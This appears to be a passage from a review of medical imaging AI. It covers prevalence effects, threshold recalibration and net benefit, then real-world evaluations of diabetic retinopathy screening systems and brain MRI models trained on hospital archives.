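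Using cognitive scores in training may even make a network worse at interpreting images. Nicolae and Mocanu trained the part of their network that processes scans so that its output matched either a person's cognitive scores or their brain volumes. Tested on scans alone, the version matched to scores was barely better than guessing at separating mild cognitive impairment from normal cognition, and about 21 points behind the version matched to volumes. They attribute this to the scores almost determining the label, which left the network little need to learn signs of shrinkage. The gap is nine scans in a single training run, and they regard it as suggestive.

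Other classifiers have the same weakness. In *HoloDx* (2025), which combines scans with clinical data, the MMSE score was one of the two most influential inputs in all three datasets. The paper presents this as agreement with clinical knowledge, but it would also be expected if the score had helped to set the label. *Differential diagnosis of neurodegenerative dementias* reports an AUC of 98 per cent for a model that separates three dementias from normal cognition, with the Clinical Dementia Rating as one of its 22 inputs. That rating measures how severe a dementia is, so it can separate healthy people from patients almost by definition, but it should help less to decide which dementia a patient has.

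Doctors use cognitive tests, so a product may reasonably use them too. When the reference diagnosis also depends on the test scores, developers can reduce the circularity by also reporting the accuracy from images alone, or by testing the model against a standard that does not depend on the scores. Xue and colleagues, whose model also uses cognitive test results, compared its predictions with biomarkers and autopsy findings.

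### What a positive result means

Patients and doctors usually want to know how likely it is that a positive result is correct. This is the positive predictive value, which depends on how common the disease is among the people tested (its prevalence):

positive predictive value = sensitivity × prevalence / [sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

Suppose a classifier has 95 per cent sensitivity and 95 per cent specificity, and a clinic tests 10,000 people.

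| Prevalence (per cent) | Diseased people flagged | Healthy people flagged | Positive results that are correct (per cent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 4,750 | 250 | 95 |
| 5 | 475 | 475 | 50 |
| 1 | 95 | 495 | 16 |

The classifier is the same in each row. At a prevalence of 1 per cent, healthy people outnumber patients 99 to 1, so a small error rate among them can produce more false alarms than there are patients. Negative results become more reliable as prevalence falls. At 1 per cent, only 5 of the 9,410 people who test negative have the disease.

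Three of the four equal classes in the Nickparvar test folder are tumours, so the prevalence there is 75 per cent. A positive result is much more likely to be right in that folder than in a clinic that scans people with headaches, few of whom have a tumour. Prevalence can also change within one hospital, for example with the season or how doctors select patients, according to *Development and evaluation of CADe systems in low-prevalence setting* (2026).

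The table assumes that sensitivity and specificity stay the same, which is often optimistic. A classifier tested on people with obvious dementia and on healthy volunteers will usually have lower sensitivity for mild cases and lower specificity among people with other brain diseases.

### Why a threshold does not transfer

A doctor may want to refer anyone whose risk of disease is above 10 per cent. A network's output equals that risk only if the network is well calibrated for the clinic's own patients. The correction for disease frequency can also give the right cut-off, and is easiest to write with odds, which are the probability of disease divided by the probability of no disease. If the network learned from equal numbers of healthy and diseased people and was well calibrated on them, then

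odds at the cut-off = odds the doctor wants / odds of disease in the clinic

If a model is calibrated on data in which half the patients have the disease, a doctor who wants to refer patients with a risk above 10 per cent needs a higher cut-off in a clinic where the disease is rarer. A risk of 10 per cent has odds of 1 to 9, or 0.111. In a clinic with 5 per cent prevalence, the odds of disease are 1 to 19, or 0.053. Dividing the first by the second gives a cut-off with odds of 2.11, which is an output of 68 per cent. With 1 per cent prevalence, the cut-off is 92 per cent. A clinic that flagged every output above 10 per cent would refer many people whose real risk was far below 10 per cent.

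In *Deployment of Image Analysis Algorithms under Prevalence Shifts*, Godau, Kalinowski and colleagues (2023) measured the effect of changing how common each class is. They trained networks for 30 public medical image tasks, including some that used MRI or fundus photographs, and tested each network on sets of images in which the most common class was up to ten times as frequent as the rarest. They drew these sets from the same source, so only the class frequencies changed.

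Calibration got worse as class frequencies moved away from those in the development data, and thresholds tuned on those data no longer gave the best decisions. When the networks' probabilities were left uncorrected, accuracy differed from its development value by up to 18 percentage points. Balanced accuracy and AUC stayed stable, as expected.

Godau and colleagues recommend estimating the new class frequencies, for example from medical records, and using them to recalibrate the probabilities. Temperature scaling alone is not enough because it does not shift the probabilities towards the more common class. Adding an adjustment for each class and weighting the calibration data by the new frequencies kept the calibration error close to zero. It also cut the average penalty for wrong decisions by 25 per cent. They still call for a test on local data, because the images may differ too. Of 53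 earlier papers that used the same datasets, only one mentioned recalibration.

Thresholds can be unreliable even before prevalence changes. Asare chose one for each class by maximising sensitivity plus specificity on his validation images, and they ranged from 0.6 to 99 per cent. The exact values were almost arbitrary, because the networks separated the validation classes so well that a wide range of thresholds would have worked about equally well. This method also ignores prevalence and the harm of each type of error.

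Another option is to send uncertain cases to a doctor. When Asare set aside the 10 per cent of test images on which each network was least confident, accuracy on the rest was 97.0 to 98.5 per cent. This only helps if a network has low confidence when it is wrong. On the external images, MedSigLIP-448 was often wrong with high confidence, so many of its errors would not have reached a doctor.

### Net benefit

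Net benefit combines correct detections and false alarms into one number, using the risk threshold *p* at which a doctor would act:

net benefit = true positives / *n* − (false positives / *n*) × *p* / (1 − *p*)

where *n* is the number of people tested. At a threshold of 10 per cent, each false positive counts for one-ninth of a true positive.

In the earlier example of 1,000 people with diabetes, the classifier produced 45 true positives and 95 false positives, so its net benefit at that threshold is 0.045 − 0.095/9, or 0.034. This is equivalent to finding 34 patients per 1,000 people with no false alarms. Referring nobody has a net benefit of zero, and referring everyone gives 0.050 − 0.950/9, or −0.056, so the classifier is the best of the three options.

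If a false alarm did so little harm that the doctor would refer a patient at a 0.5 per cent risk of disease, referring everyone would be slightly better than using the classifier, because the classifier misses five patients. If the doctor's threshold for referral were above about 32 per cent, referring nobody would be better. The classifier is therefore useful only at thresholds between about 0.6 and 32 per cent, although its sensitivity and specificity stay at 90 per cent.

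Asare applied the formula to a hypothetical use of his networks, in which they would move MRI scans with a suspected tumour to the front of a specialist's reading queue. He adjusted the results to a tumour prevalence of 10 per cent and chose a threshold of 10 per cent. The five networks he tabulated had a net benefit of 0.0956 to 0.0987, while a perfect network would have 0.100. Per 1,000 scans, they would miss 0.7 to 4.4 tumours and move at most 4.5 scans without a tumour to the front.

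These results are not evidence of clinical value, and Asare does not claim they are. Almost all the healthy images came from Br35H, so the networks may have distinguished images by source as well as by disease. The calculation adjusts the prevalence but still leaves out the strokes, infections and metastases in a real queue. A network that prioritised only tumours could delay a patient with a stroke, and the formula as he used it does not count that harm.

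The estimate also depends on which images are used to test the model. Based on the internal test, Swin-V2-S would miss 4.4 tumours per 1,000 scans. On the external images, it labelled 13 per cent of tumours as healthy, which would mean about 13 missed per 1,000 scans at the same prevalence. The comparison is approximate because the external figure is based on the model's most probable class, not the 10 per cent threshold.

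Asare's analysis treats each slice as a separate examination and has no data on how radiologists would respond to the networks' warnings. Hospitals usually read urgent requests first already, so a fair comparison would be with that practice rather than with a queue without priorities. The analysis also did not measure whether reading a scan sooner would change a patient's treatment or survival.

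## How have retinal screening systems performed in real screening programmes?

Automated screening for diabetic retinopathy is more established in routine care than automated classification of brain tumours or Alzheimer's disease. Companies sell regulated systems, and independent teams have compared several of them on the same patients' photographs. In those comparisons, most systems recognised severe retinopathy about as well as human graders did, but the systems varied widely in how many healthy people they flagged and how they handled blurred photographs.

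### From stored photographs to a clinical trial

Gulshan, Peng and colleagues tested Google's 2016 classifier on photographs that clinics had already taken, so their results don't show whether ordinary clinic staff could take photographs good enough for the network to use. Reviews quote different results for the network because they report it at different thresholds. *Artificial Intelligence in Diabetic Retinopathy and Diabetic Macular Edema* gives 90.3 per cent sensitivity and 98.1 per cent specificity, while *A Roadmap for National Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Croatia* gives sensitivity above 96 per cent and specificity above 93 per cent.

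Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues (2018), in *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system*, tested IDx-DR, a system made by IDx. The company locked the software before the trial began. Existing staff at ten primary care sites had four hours of training, then photographed people with diabetes who had no history of retinopathy. The software checked the quality of two photographs of each eye within seconds, so that staff could retake poor ones. It then reported whether it had detected more than mild retinopathy.

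The reference standard used better images than the software received. Certified photographers took OCT scans and wide stereoscopic photographs that covered more than twice as much of the retina as those given to the software. A specialist reading centre in Wisconsin graded them. The trial counted a negative result as a miss even if the only signs of disease lay outside the software's photographs.

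The trial enrolled 900 people and analysed 819. To get enough cases, the organisers recruited 319 of the 819 through a strategy that favoured people likely to have retinopathy. About 32 per cent of these 319 had more than mild retinopathy, compared with 19 per cent of the rest.

IDx-DR flagged 173 of the 198 people with the disease. After correction for the recruitment strategy, sensitivity was 87.2 per cent and specificity 90.7 per cent, against goals of 85 and 82.5 per cent agreed beforehand. The 95 per cent interval for sensitivity runs from 81.8 to 91.2 per cent, so the true value could be below the goal. The system flagged all 16 people with proliferative retinopathy, the most advanced stage, in which fragile new vessels grow. With so few cases, its true sensitivity for that stage could still be about 83 per cent.

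An almost identical version of the system had reached 97 per cent sensitivity on a laboratory dataset. Abràmoff and colleagues attribute the fall of about ten points to a stricter reference standard, photographs taken by newly trained staff, and the enrolment of patients as they came instead of the selection of images. They also cite studies in which ophthalmologists examining the eye directly found only 33 to 73 per cent of cases by the same grading scale, compared with the system's 87 per cent.

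### Photographs that nobody can grade

Some photographs are too dark or blurred to grade, often because of a cataract, a small pupil or a badly lit room. A study's results depend on how it counts these photographs. Suppose 1,000 people attend screening and 100 have referable disease. The photographs of 100 people are ungradable, including 20 with the disease. Among the other 900, the software flags 72 of the 80 people with the disease and 82 of the 820 without it.

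| Treatment of the 100 ungradable cases | Sensitivity (per cent) | Specificity (per cent) | People sent for further checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left out | 90 | 90 | 154 |
| Counted as cleared | 72 | 91 | 154 |
| Counted as flagged | 92 | 82 | 254 |

Screening programmes normally send people with ungradable photographs for further checks, so the last row is closest to practice. Many published studies use the method in the first row.

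The IDx-DR trial left ungradable cases out of its main result. The software gave no answer for 33 of the 852 people who had a reference grade, and ten of those 33 had more than mild retinopathy. The raw sensitivity would be 88 per cent if those ten were counted as flagged and 83 per cent if they were counted as missed. Another 40 people had no completed reference grade, and Abràmoff and colleagues calculated that the sensitivity would have been 80.7 per cent if the software had been wrong about all of them.

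Almost a quarter of participants (23.6 per cent) needed eye drops to widen their pupils for usable photographs, and about a fifth needed three retakes. Nearly half of the people left out of the analysis had a lens that was cloudy or impossible to assess, compared with a tenth of those included.

### The systems cleared in the United States

The FDA has cleared three systems to give a result without a doctor reading the photographs. The first was IDx-DR, now sold as LumineticsCore, and Eyenuk's EyeArt followed in 2020. The third, AEYE-DS, needs only one photograph of each eye. *Autonomous AI-driven point-of-care screening for diabetic retinopathy* (Dvey-Aharon, Livne and colleagues, 2026) reports three trials of AEYE-DS. Several of the researchers work for its maker, AEYE Health.

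| System | Cleared | Sensitivity (per cent) | Specificity (per cent) | Photographs per eye |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LumineticsCore (IDx-DR) | 2018 | 87 | 91 | 2 |
| EyeArt | 2020 | 96 | 88 | 2 |
| AEYE-DS, desktop camera | 2022 | 93 | 91 | 1 |
| AEYE-DS, handheld camera | 2024 | 92 and 93 | 94 and 89 | 1 |

Dvey-Aharon and colleagues present AEYE-DS as more accurate than IDx-DR, but the trials were too small to establish this. The published percentages for the desktop trial imply that AEYE-DS detected disease in 53 of the 57 people who had it. This gives a confidence interval of 83 to 97 per cent, which overlaps most of the interval for IDx-DR. The trials of the two systems also enrolled different people, and one of the two handheld trials of AEYE-DS reused 317 participants from the desktop trial.

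The camera can affect a screening system's accuracy as much as the software does. LumineticsGo, a version of IDx-DR for a handheld camera, had about 81 per cent sensitivity and 82 per cent specificity, according to Dvey-Aharon and colleagues. *Mitigation of AI adoption bias through an improved autonomous AI system* describes the study behind those figures, conducted at eight American primary care sites in 2023. The handheld camera took one photograph per eye instead of the desktop camera's two, and its images had less contrast and showed a smaller area of the retina.

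Clearance has not led to wide use. Dvey-Aharon and colleagues say the two older systems perform under 0.1 per cent of diabetic eye screenings in the United States. They blame eye drops, bulky cameras and examinations of up to 30 minutes, though as competitors they have an interest in that explanation. *Artificial intelligence in retinal care* cites the maker's report that more than 1,000 clinics have IDx-DR. Both figures could be right if most of those clinics rarely use it.

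### Seven systems on American veterans

*Multicenter, Head-to-Head, Real-World Validation Study* (Lee, Yanagihara and colleagues, 2021) compared seven algorithms from five companies on the same 311,604 images from 23,724 veterans. A company's trial of its own product cannot provide this comparison. Veterans' hospitals in Seattle and Atlanta had taken the images for routine screening between 2006 and 2018. The companies supplied the algorithms on locked computers with no internet connection. No company had used the images for development, and the researchers removed none for poor quality.

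Sensitivity ranged from 51.0 to 85.9 per cent and specificity from 60.4 to 83.7 per cent, measured against the hospitals' original grades. These figures are not comparable with those from the American trials, because the veterans' service refers people with any retinopathy, however mild, or with ungradable photographs, and both groups counted as positive cases.

The second rule had a large effect. Of the 8,465 positive screening visits, 3,861 were positive only because a grader could not judge the photographs. An algorithm that flagged every visit with retinopathy but cleared all the ungradable ones would have had a sensitivity of 54 per cent. Part of the range therefore reflects how often an algorithm rejected the same photographs as the human graders, rather than how well it recognised the disease.

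The two sites differed most in the quality of their photographs. Atlanta widened every patient's pupils, trained its technicians extensively and retook poor photographs, and 2.5 per cent of its visits were ungradable. In Seattle, which did not routinely use pupil-widening drops, 16.2 per cent were ungradable.

Lee and colleagues reported retinopathy in 30 per cent of visits in Seattle and 15 per cent in Atlanta, but these percentages include ungradable visits. Without them, 13.7 per cent of visits in Seattle and 12.3 per cent in Atlanta showed retinopathy. Of the algorithms' positive results, 42 to 63 per cent were correct in Seattle and 25 to 39 per cent in Atlanta. Much of that difference probably arose because Seattle had more ungradable photographs, which counted as positives and were easy to flag correctly.

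For a fairer comparison with people, three doctors regraded 735 visits without knowing the original grades, and a retina specialist settled their disagreements. Against this standard, the hospitals' own graders had 82.2 per cent sensitivity and 84.4 per cent specificity. One algorithm matched them on both measures, and two had higher sensitivity (92.7 per cent) but lower specificity.

Results for advanced disease were more worrying. The hospitals' graders had caught every gradable case of moderate or more severe retinopathy, while three algorithms did significantly worse. One of them detected 32 of 43 cases of proliferative retinopathy, a sensitivity of 74.4 per cent. The confidence interval is wide, about 60 to 85 per cent, but even 85 per cent would be poor for the stage most likely to cause blindness.

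The published confidence intervals for overall sensitivity are probably too narrow. The interval for the human graders is 80.8 to 83.6 per cent. An interval that narrow would require about 2,800 independent diseased cases, but the regraded set had only 735 visits in total.

### Eight systems in North East London

*Automated retinal image analysis systems to triage for grading of diabetic retinopathy* (Rudnicka, Shakespeare and colleagues, *The Lancet Digital Health*, 2025) is the largest independent comparison. It ran eight commercial systems on 1.2 million images from the North East London screening programme. They came from 202,886 consecutive visits by 126,365 people in 2021 and 2022, of which 201,438 had complete grades. Staff widened the patients' pupils and took at least two photographs of each eye. The companies had no access to the human grades, and none had trained its system on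 these images.

The researchers tested the systems as a first filter. A person would still grade every visit that the software flagged, but not the visits it cleared. A false alarm would therefore take up a grader's time but would not send a healthy person to hospital.

The reference standard was the programme's final human grade for the worse eye. Up to three people graded each visit, but a second person checked only 10 per cent of the visits that the first grader called free of retinopathy. If the software found disease that the first grader had missed, it could therefore count as a false alarm. This also favours the human graders in any comparison with the software.

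Sensitivity depended strongly on disease severity. The table shows the share of visits each system flagged, with a separate column for people with no retinopathy. Referable disease includes mild retinopathy with maculopathy (signs of damage at the centre of the retina).

| System | Mild with maculopathy (per cent) | Moderate to severe (per cent) | Proliferative (per cent) | All referable (per cent) | No retinopathy (per cent) |
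|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NEC | 98.3 | 99.8 | 99.5 | 98.7 | 61.4 |
| EyeArt | 97.8 | 99.8 | 99.4 | 98.2 | 26.4 |
| EyeCheckup | 94.8 | 99.6 | 97.5 | 95.8 | 50.6 |
| OphtAI | 87.3 | 98.5 | 95.8 | 89.8 | 13.2 |
| DRISTi | 83.7 | 98.0 | 98.7 | 87.2 | 38.9 |
| Remidio | 83.5 | 98.9 | 97.1 | 87.0 | 8.6 |
| MONA | 79.9 | 98.4 | 96.8 | 84.2 | 4.3 |
| Retmarker | 79.5 | 96.7 | 97.7 | 83.7 | 18.2 |

Every system flagged at least 95.8 per cent of proliferative cases, the same share that the programme's first graders had marked as referable. The overall column mostly reflects milder disease, because 18,620 of the 24,479 referable visits were for mild retinopathy with maculopathy, on which human graders also disagree more often.

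Differences in sensitivity do not fully explain the range in false positive rates, from 4.3 to 61.4 per cent. NEC and EyeArt caught almost the same share of referable disease, but NEC flagged more than twice as many people without retinopathy. DRISTi and Remidio also had nearly equal sensitivity, but their false positive rates were 38.9 and 8.6 per cent. Cases missed by the first graders cannot explain gaps this large, because all eight systems were compared with the same reference grades.

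The English programme expects its human graders to exceed 85 per cent sensitivity and 80 per cent specificity for referable disease. Six of the eight systems exceeded the sensitivity threshold, but only Remidio exceeded both, with a specificity of 80.9 per cent. Low specificity is less serious in a first filter than in a final decision, but it leaves more visits for people to grade. NEC would have left 73 per cent of visits for people to grade, and MONA 23 per cent.

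EyeArt flagged about 52,000 more visits than MONA, out of 201,438. It also caught about 3,400 more cases of referable disease, of which about 50 were proliferative. A programme using EyeArt would therefore have roughly 1,000 extra visits to grade for each additional proliferative case.

Retinal Physician estimates that the "best-performing" system, MONA, would remove 1.7 million of England's 2.2 million yearly screening visits from the queue for human grading. However, MONA's sensitivity for referable disease was below the minimum for human graders.

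Rudnicka and colleagues looked at people with referable disease and good eyesight whom the software had missed. Depending on the system, 5 to 24 of them had needed an urgent hospital referral, and the programme had scheduled most of the others for repeat photographs within six months. Also flagging everyone with reduced eyesight raised the range of sensitivity to 87–99 per cent and only slightly increased the number of visits left for human graders.

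#### Ethnic group and age

Few earlier studies had enough patients to compare ethnic groups. The London team made its study large enough to measure sensitivity for proliferative disease with similar precision in White, Black and South Asian people. Each system's sensitivity for moderate-to-severe and proliferative disease typically varied by less than 2 percentage points between groups, but the differences were larger for referable disease as a whole.

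| System | White (per cent) | Black (per cent) | South Asian (per cent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| NEC | 99.1 | 98.2 | 98.6 |
| EyeArt | 97.8 | 98.5 | 98.3 |
| EyeCheckup | 96.4 | 94.2 | 96.1 |
| OphtAI | 92.4 | 87.4 | 89.3 |
| DRISTi | 91.0 | 83.9 | 86.4 |
| Remidio | 87.8 | 85.3 | 87.1 |
| MONA | 82.5 | 84.0 | 84.6 |
| Retmarker | 87.6 | 80.3 | 82.8 |

DRISTi passed the 85 per cent limit overall but not among Black patients. It was less likely to flag Black than White patients whether or not they had referable disease, and among those without it, it flagged 37.8 per cent of Black and 54.4 per cent of White people. EyeArt had almost equal sensitivity in all three groups, but flagged 48.1 per cent of Black and 35.8 per cent of White people without referable disease. Rudnicka and colleagues describe performance as equitable, which is fair for the severe stages but overstated for the milder disease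 that makes up most referrals.

Age made a bigger difference. MONA's sensitivity for referable disease was 90.2 per cent in people under 30 and 76.2 per cent in those aged 75 or over. Human graders also did worse with older people. Over eight years in two London programmes, the first human grader recognised 99.4 per cent of active proliferative disease in people under 30 but 91.7 per cent in the oldest group. Rudnicka and colleagues think the likely cause is poorer photographs of older eyes.

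#### Blurred photographs in London

All these percentages exclude visits that human graders found ungradable. Including them lowered every system's sensitivity, from 98.2 to 97.8 per cent for EyeArt and from 84.2 to 75.2 per cent for MONA. Based on the published counts, there were about 5,600 ungradable visits. EyeArt flagged about 96 per cent of them and MONA about 37 per cent, so MONA cleared most of them. With these visits included, MONA's sensitivity for people aged 75 or over was 59.1 per cent.

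### What voluntary participation does to the results

Rudnicka and colleagues invited 25 companies, and eight took part. Lee and colleagues invited 23, and five took part, even though they promised not to reveal which algorithm belonged to which company. A hospital therefore cannot tell from their paper which product missed a quarter of the proliferative cases.

Companies that expect to do badly have a reason not to take part in evaluations. For example, Duggal, Chauhan and colleagues invited five companies to an evaluation in India, reported in *Real-World Evaluation of AI-Driven Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Public Health Settings* (2025). One declined, and a product with FDA approval left the study after an interim analysis showed low specificity. The abstract describes this as a withdrawal and the main text as an exclusion, but either way the final comparison leaves out the product's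 results.

Companies may also be more willing to join a comparison in a setting they know. *Active Learning Under Expert-Budget Constraints* reports that EyeArt had already been tested on 30,405 English screening visits, with 95.7 per cent sensitivity. The makers of IDx-DR and Google's system were invited to both the American and the London comparisons and took part in neither, but this does not show that their systems would have done badly.

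In the London study, six of the eight systems tested had more than 85 per cent sensitivity for referable disease. If the 17 absent systems were included, the share above that threshold could be anywhere from 24 per cent, if none of them passed, to 92 per cent, if all did. The results are therefore good evidence about the eight named products, in the versions tested, but almost no evidence about the rest of the market.

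In *UK researchers test performance of AI algorithms* (2025), an article in the optometry magazine OT, Rudnicka called the eight systems "safe for use in the NHS". The evidence on severe disease supports this for most of them as a first filter. The study's conclusion that systems which match human graders on severe disease can safely be used in screening programmes worldwide goes beyond its data, because London's programme has trained staff, eye drops and quality checks that many clinics lack.

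### What happens in ordinary clinics

Thailand has about 1,500 ophthalmologists, half of them in Bangkok, for some 4.5 million people with diabetes. *Deep learning versus human graders for classifying diabetic retinopathy severity* cites this shortage as a reason to use automated screening there. In *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics* (2020), Beede, Baylor and colleagues observed and interviewed nurses using Google's system in 11 Thai clinics. They found that conditions in the clinics affected both the system's performance and the nurses' work.

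A later study used a deep learning system during live screening at several Thai sites. According to Retinal Physician, the system performed as well as retina specialists, but its quality check rejected 8 to 39 per cent of the images. Poor lighting, limited internet connections and disrupted routines also hampered the screening. Accuracy calculated only on accepted images would not reveal these problems, and patients whose images are rejected still need an examination.

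Duggal and colleagues first tested three systems on 250 people in and around Chandigarh, India, using a portable camera without eye drops. One system marked 446 of 500 eyes as having retinopathy, while graders found it in 133. Its sensitivity was 97.7 per cent and its specificity 14.3 per cent. The best of the three had 68.4 per cent sensitivity and 96.0 per cent specificity. Its maker spent four months adapting it before a rural health centre in Punjab used it on 343 people.

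The paper's reported sensitivity of 99.6 per cent for any retinopathy at the health centre cannot be right, because the software flagged 124 eyes and the graders found retinopathy in 189, so it can have detected at most 66 per cent of them. The paper attributes the improvement to the extra training, but its other figures fit if the sensitivity was swapped with the reported specificity of 64.7 per cent, which would make the sensitivity no better than before. Sensitivity was 78.9 per cent for disease serious enough to refer and 26.5 per cent for swelling at the macula.

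The software also rejected only four eyes, while graders judged 50 ungradable, 21 of them because of cataracts. Lighting and power problems at first made 26 per cent of images ungradable, but a darkened room, sturdier equipment and other changes raised the share of usable images to 95.6 per cent.

Finding the disease often did not lead to treatment. The health centre referred 64 people, and the researchers could confirm that nine of them (14 per cent) had sought care. More may have sought care, since the team reached only 28 of the 64 by telephone. Five of the nine went to places with no eye service. The most common reason people gave for not going was the harvest.

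Berrada, Crenier and colleagues (2026) tested a system without eye drops in a diabetes clinic at the Erasmus Hospital in Belgium. Sensitivity for referable disease was 88.9 per cent and specificity was 98.7 per cent. The main analysis covered 353 of the 405 people screened, and a single retina specialist graded the images for reference. The result is encouraging for a hospital clinic, but including the other 52 people could change it considerably if many of them had the disease.

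*Validation of artificial intelligence algorithm LuxIA for screening of diabetic retinopathy* (Abreu-Gonzalez, Susanna-González and colleagues, 2025) compared the algorithm's accuracy on images from two makes of camera. Five Spanish hospitals photographed 945 people with Topcon cameras and, where available, with a ZEISS camera as well. Sensitivity for more than mild retinopathy was 97.1 per cent on the Topcon images and 83.3 per cent on the ZEISS images. Specificity differed much less, at 94.8 and 92.3 per cent.

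Even the lower sensitivity may be an overestimate. The study required pupils at least 3 millimetres wide, and staff checked the quality of every image twice before using it. It also left out 45 people whose grade the three specialists could not agree on, and these were probably among the hardest to classify. *Evaluating a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Grading System* cites a fall of about 20 per cent in the proportion of gradable images when field workers use handheld cameras without eye drops.

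### Do more people get examined, and does it save their sight?

An accurate screening system helps patients only if they attend screening and then receive treatment. A randomised trial called ACCESS offered young people with diabetes either an automated eye examination at their clinic or the usual referral to an eye specialist. Retinal Physician reports that everyone offered the automated examination completed an examination, compared with 22 per cent of those referred to a specialist.

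The difference is large, and random assignment makes it much stronger evidence than a comparison of clinics. Most of the difference probably comes from having the camera in the room, since people offered the automated examination did not need another appointment. A camera whose photographs went to a human grader might have achieved a similar completion rate, although patients would have waited longer for a result. Retinal Physician also cites a 2025 meta-analysis in which automated screening increased attendance at follow-up appointments.

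The evidence on cost comes mainly from models. Lee and colleagues multiplied a doctor's pay for ten minutes of grading by the share of visits that an algorithm would clear. The three algorithms that matched human graders on moderate or worse disease were worth $15 to $18 per visit if they replaced grading by ophthalmologists, and $8 to $9 if they replaced grading by optometrists. A hospital paying more than that per visit would lose money, even before the cost of connecting the software to its records.

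Singapore uses a system called SELENA+ nationally, backed by human graders, and a model estimated a 20 per cent saving in screening costs there. Rudnicka and colleagues cite an estimated saving of £8 million to £10 million a year for England, but it is based on older software, and they call for a new calculation. These figures exclude the cost of treating additional patients.

Evidence that automated screening prevents blindness is indirect. England introduced organised screening with human graders, and by 2009–10 diabetic retinopathy was no longer the leading cause of certified blindness among working-age adults there. An automated system could preserve that benefit if it found as much serious disease as human graders do and patients still received treatment. *A Roadmap for National Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Croatia* notes that most studies of these systems measure accuracy, not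 patient outcomes. The studies tabulated in *Real-World Performance of Artificial Intelligence in Diabetic Retinopathy Screening*, a 2026 systematic review, are also mostly validation, diagnostic and pilot studies.

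## How do brain MRI systems perform on ordinary hospital patients?

Most evidence on how brain MRI systems perform outside research cohorts comes from archived hospital scans. Researchers run a model on these scans and compare its output with the hospital's records, so the model does not affect patients' care. Results are much better for tumours than for dementia, and software with regulatory clearance performs narrower tasks than diagnosis.

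### Dementia classifiers in 39 Paris hospitals

Research cohorts such as ADNI consist of volunteers scanned under agreed protocols. Bottani and colleagues (2023) tested dementia classifiers without that control, using routine scans from 39 hospitals in the Greater Paris area, and compared the results with those on ADNI (*Evaluation of MRI-based machine learning approaches for computer-aided diagnosis of dementia*). They identified the patients by the diagnostic codes in their hospital records.

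*Contrast-enhanced to non-contrast-enhanced image translation to exploit a clinical data warehouse* describes how researchers prepared scans from the same archive. A neuroradiologist selected the right type of scan from the file descriptions. The team then flagged scans taken after an injection of gadolinium, a contrast agent that makes some tumours and inflamed tissue look brighter. They also graded each image for contrast, movement and noise from 0 to 2, and labelled it low quality if any grade was 2.

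A program can learn to use gadolinium or signs of patient movement as a shortcut instead of detecting dementia itself. Doctors often request gadolinium when they suspect a tumour, and people with dementia may find it harder to lie still. Suppose 70 per cent of patients without dementia had the injection, but only 20 per cent of those with dementia. A program that labelled every scan without gadolinium as dementia would be right for 80 per cent of the patients with dementia and 70 per cent of the others. Its balanced accuracy, the average of those two figures, would be 75 per cent, although it used no sign of the disease.

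Bottani and colleagues found that gadolinium and image quality had raised balanced accuracy by more than 17 percentage points. They described the performance without these biases as "very poor". The classifiers did considerably worse on the hospital scans than on ADNI, with or without the biases.

Diagnostic codes are a weak reference standard, so wrong labels may explain some of the low accuracy. They do not explain the 17-point gain, which came from differences between the groups in how often patients had injections and how often images were poor. Training on more hospital scans alone would therefore not solve the problem, because the archive contains the same shortcut.

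### Training on a hospital's whole archive

A group at the University of Michigan has trained several models on almost all the brain scans in its hospital system. Lyu, Harake and colleagues (2025, *Learning neuroimaging models from health system-scale data*) trained one of them, Prima, on 221,147 MRI studies from more than 170,000 patients. A study is one complete examination, usually with several types of scan. Prima processes all of them together, whereas the brain tumour benchmarks supply single slices.

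There were too many studies to label by hand, so the team searched the radiologists' reports for keywords and asked GPT-4, a language model, whether each report supported a given diagnosis. The 52 diagnoses included tumours, strokes, infections and malformations. GPT-4's labels were about 94 per cent accurate in a sample checked against an expert's labels. The reference standard is therefore the radiologist's report, with some labelling errors added.

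The test of Prima covered all 29,435 patients who had a brain MRI in the health system between June 2023 and May 2024, which avoids the patient selection that makes many benchmarks too easy. Prima's average AUC across the 52 diagnoses was 0.90 from the images alone and 0.92 when it also received the patient's history and the reason for the scan. Some of that gain may come from scan requests that already named the disease, since many hospital scans are follow-ups.

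Returning patients may have helped Prima in another way. Its training data ran to the end of May 2023 and the test excluded nobody, so the same person could have scans in both. Returning patients were common in the group's later data. For a newer model, Zhao, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *A frontier machine intelligence for human neuroimaging*, set aside 24,360 studies from July 2025 onwards and had to remove 25,817 earlier studies of the same patients from the training data.

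Prima's AUC was lowest for arachnoid cysts (0.78) and highest for high-grade glioma (0.997), a group of fast-growing brain tumours. The glioma result looks better than the results on the Kaggle images, where glioma was the hardest class. Having whole examinations to work with may have helped Prima, but many glioma patients at a large referral hospital have also already had surgery. A hole left by surgery, with new growth beside it, is easier to recognise than an untreated tumour. A hospital that wants help with first diagnoses would need the AUC for untreated patients alone.

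Prima could have an average AUC of 0.92 and still cause many false alarms, because it checks each scan for 52 diagnoses. If its thresholds gave 95 per cent specificity for each diagnosis and the errors were independent, 93 per cent of completely normal scans would get at least one false alarm (1 − 0.95⁵²). Real errors overlap, so the true share would be lower, but a hospital would still need to set much stricter thresholds than for a test of one disease.

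The University of Michigan's *AI Revolutionizes Brain MRI Diagnosis* advertises accuracy "reaching 97.5%". That wording describes a best result, and the figure is well above the average AUC, which is a different measure from accuracy.

Lyu and colleagues also trained Prima to rank scans by urgency. Its scores correlated at 0.69 with a three-level scale that the team derived from the diagnoses. The possible benefit is large, because the average wait for a report at Michigan rose from about 18 hours in 2012 to more than two days in 2024. Patients from sparsely populated areas were two to five times as likely as those from cities to wait a week. Prima produces a result in under three seconds, but waits would get shorter only if radiologists read the urgent scans sooner, which the team did not test.

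#### Pretraining without labels

Kondepudi, Rao and colleagues (2025), in *Health system learning achieves generalist neuroimaging models*, trained a model called NeuroVFM on 5.24 million MRI and CT volumes from 566,915 studies in the Michigan archive. During pretraining they hid about 85 per cent of each volume and trained the network to predict its own internal description of the hidden part. This step needs no reports or diagnoses.

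They then trained small classifiers on the frozen network's output, using labels that GPT-4.1-mini had extracted from the reports. Over the same 12 months as Prima's test, the average AUC was 0.925 for 74 MRI diagnoses and 0.927 for 82 CT diagnoses. Performance rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of positive examples, so each tenfold increase in cases of a disease brought a similar gain. Performance will therefore be lower for rare diseases, even with a very large archive.

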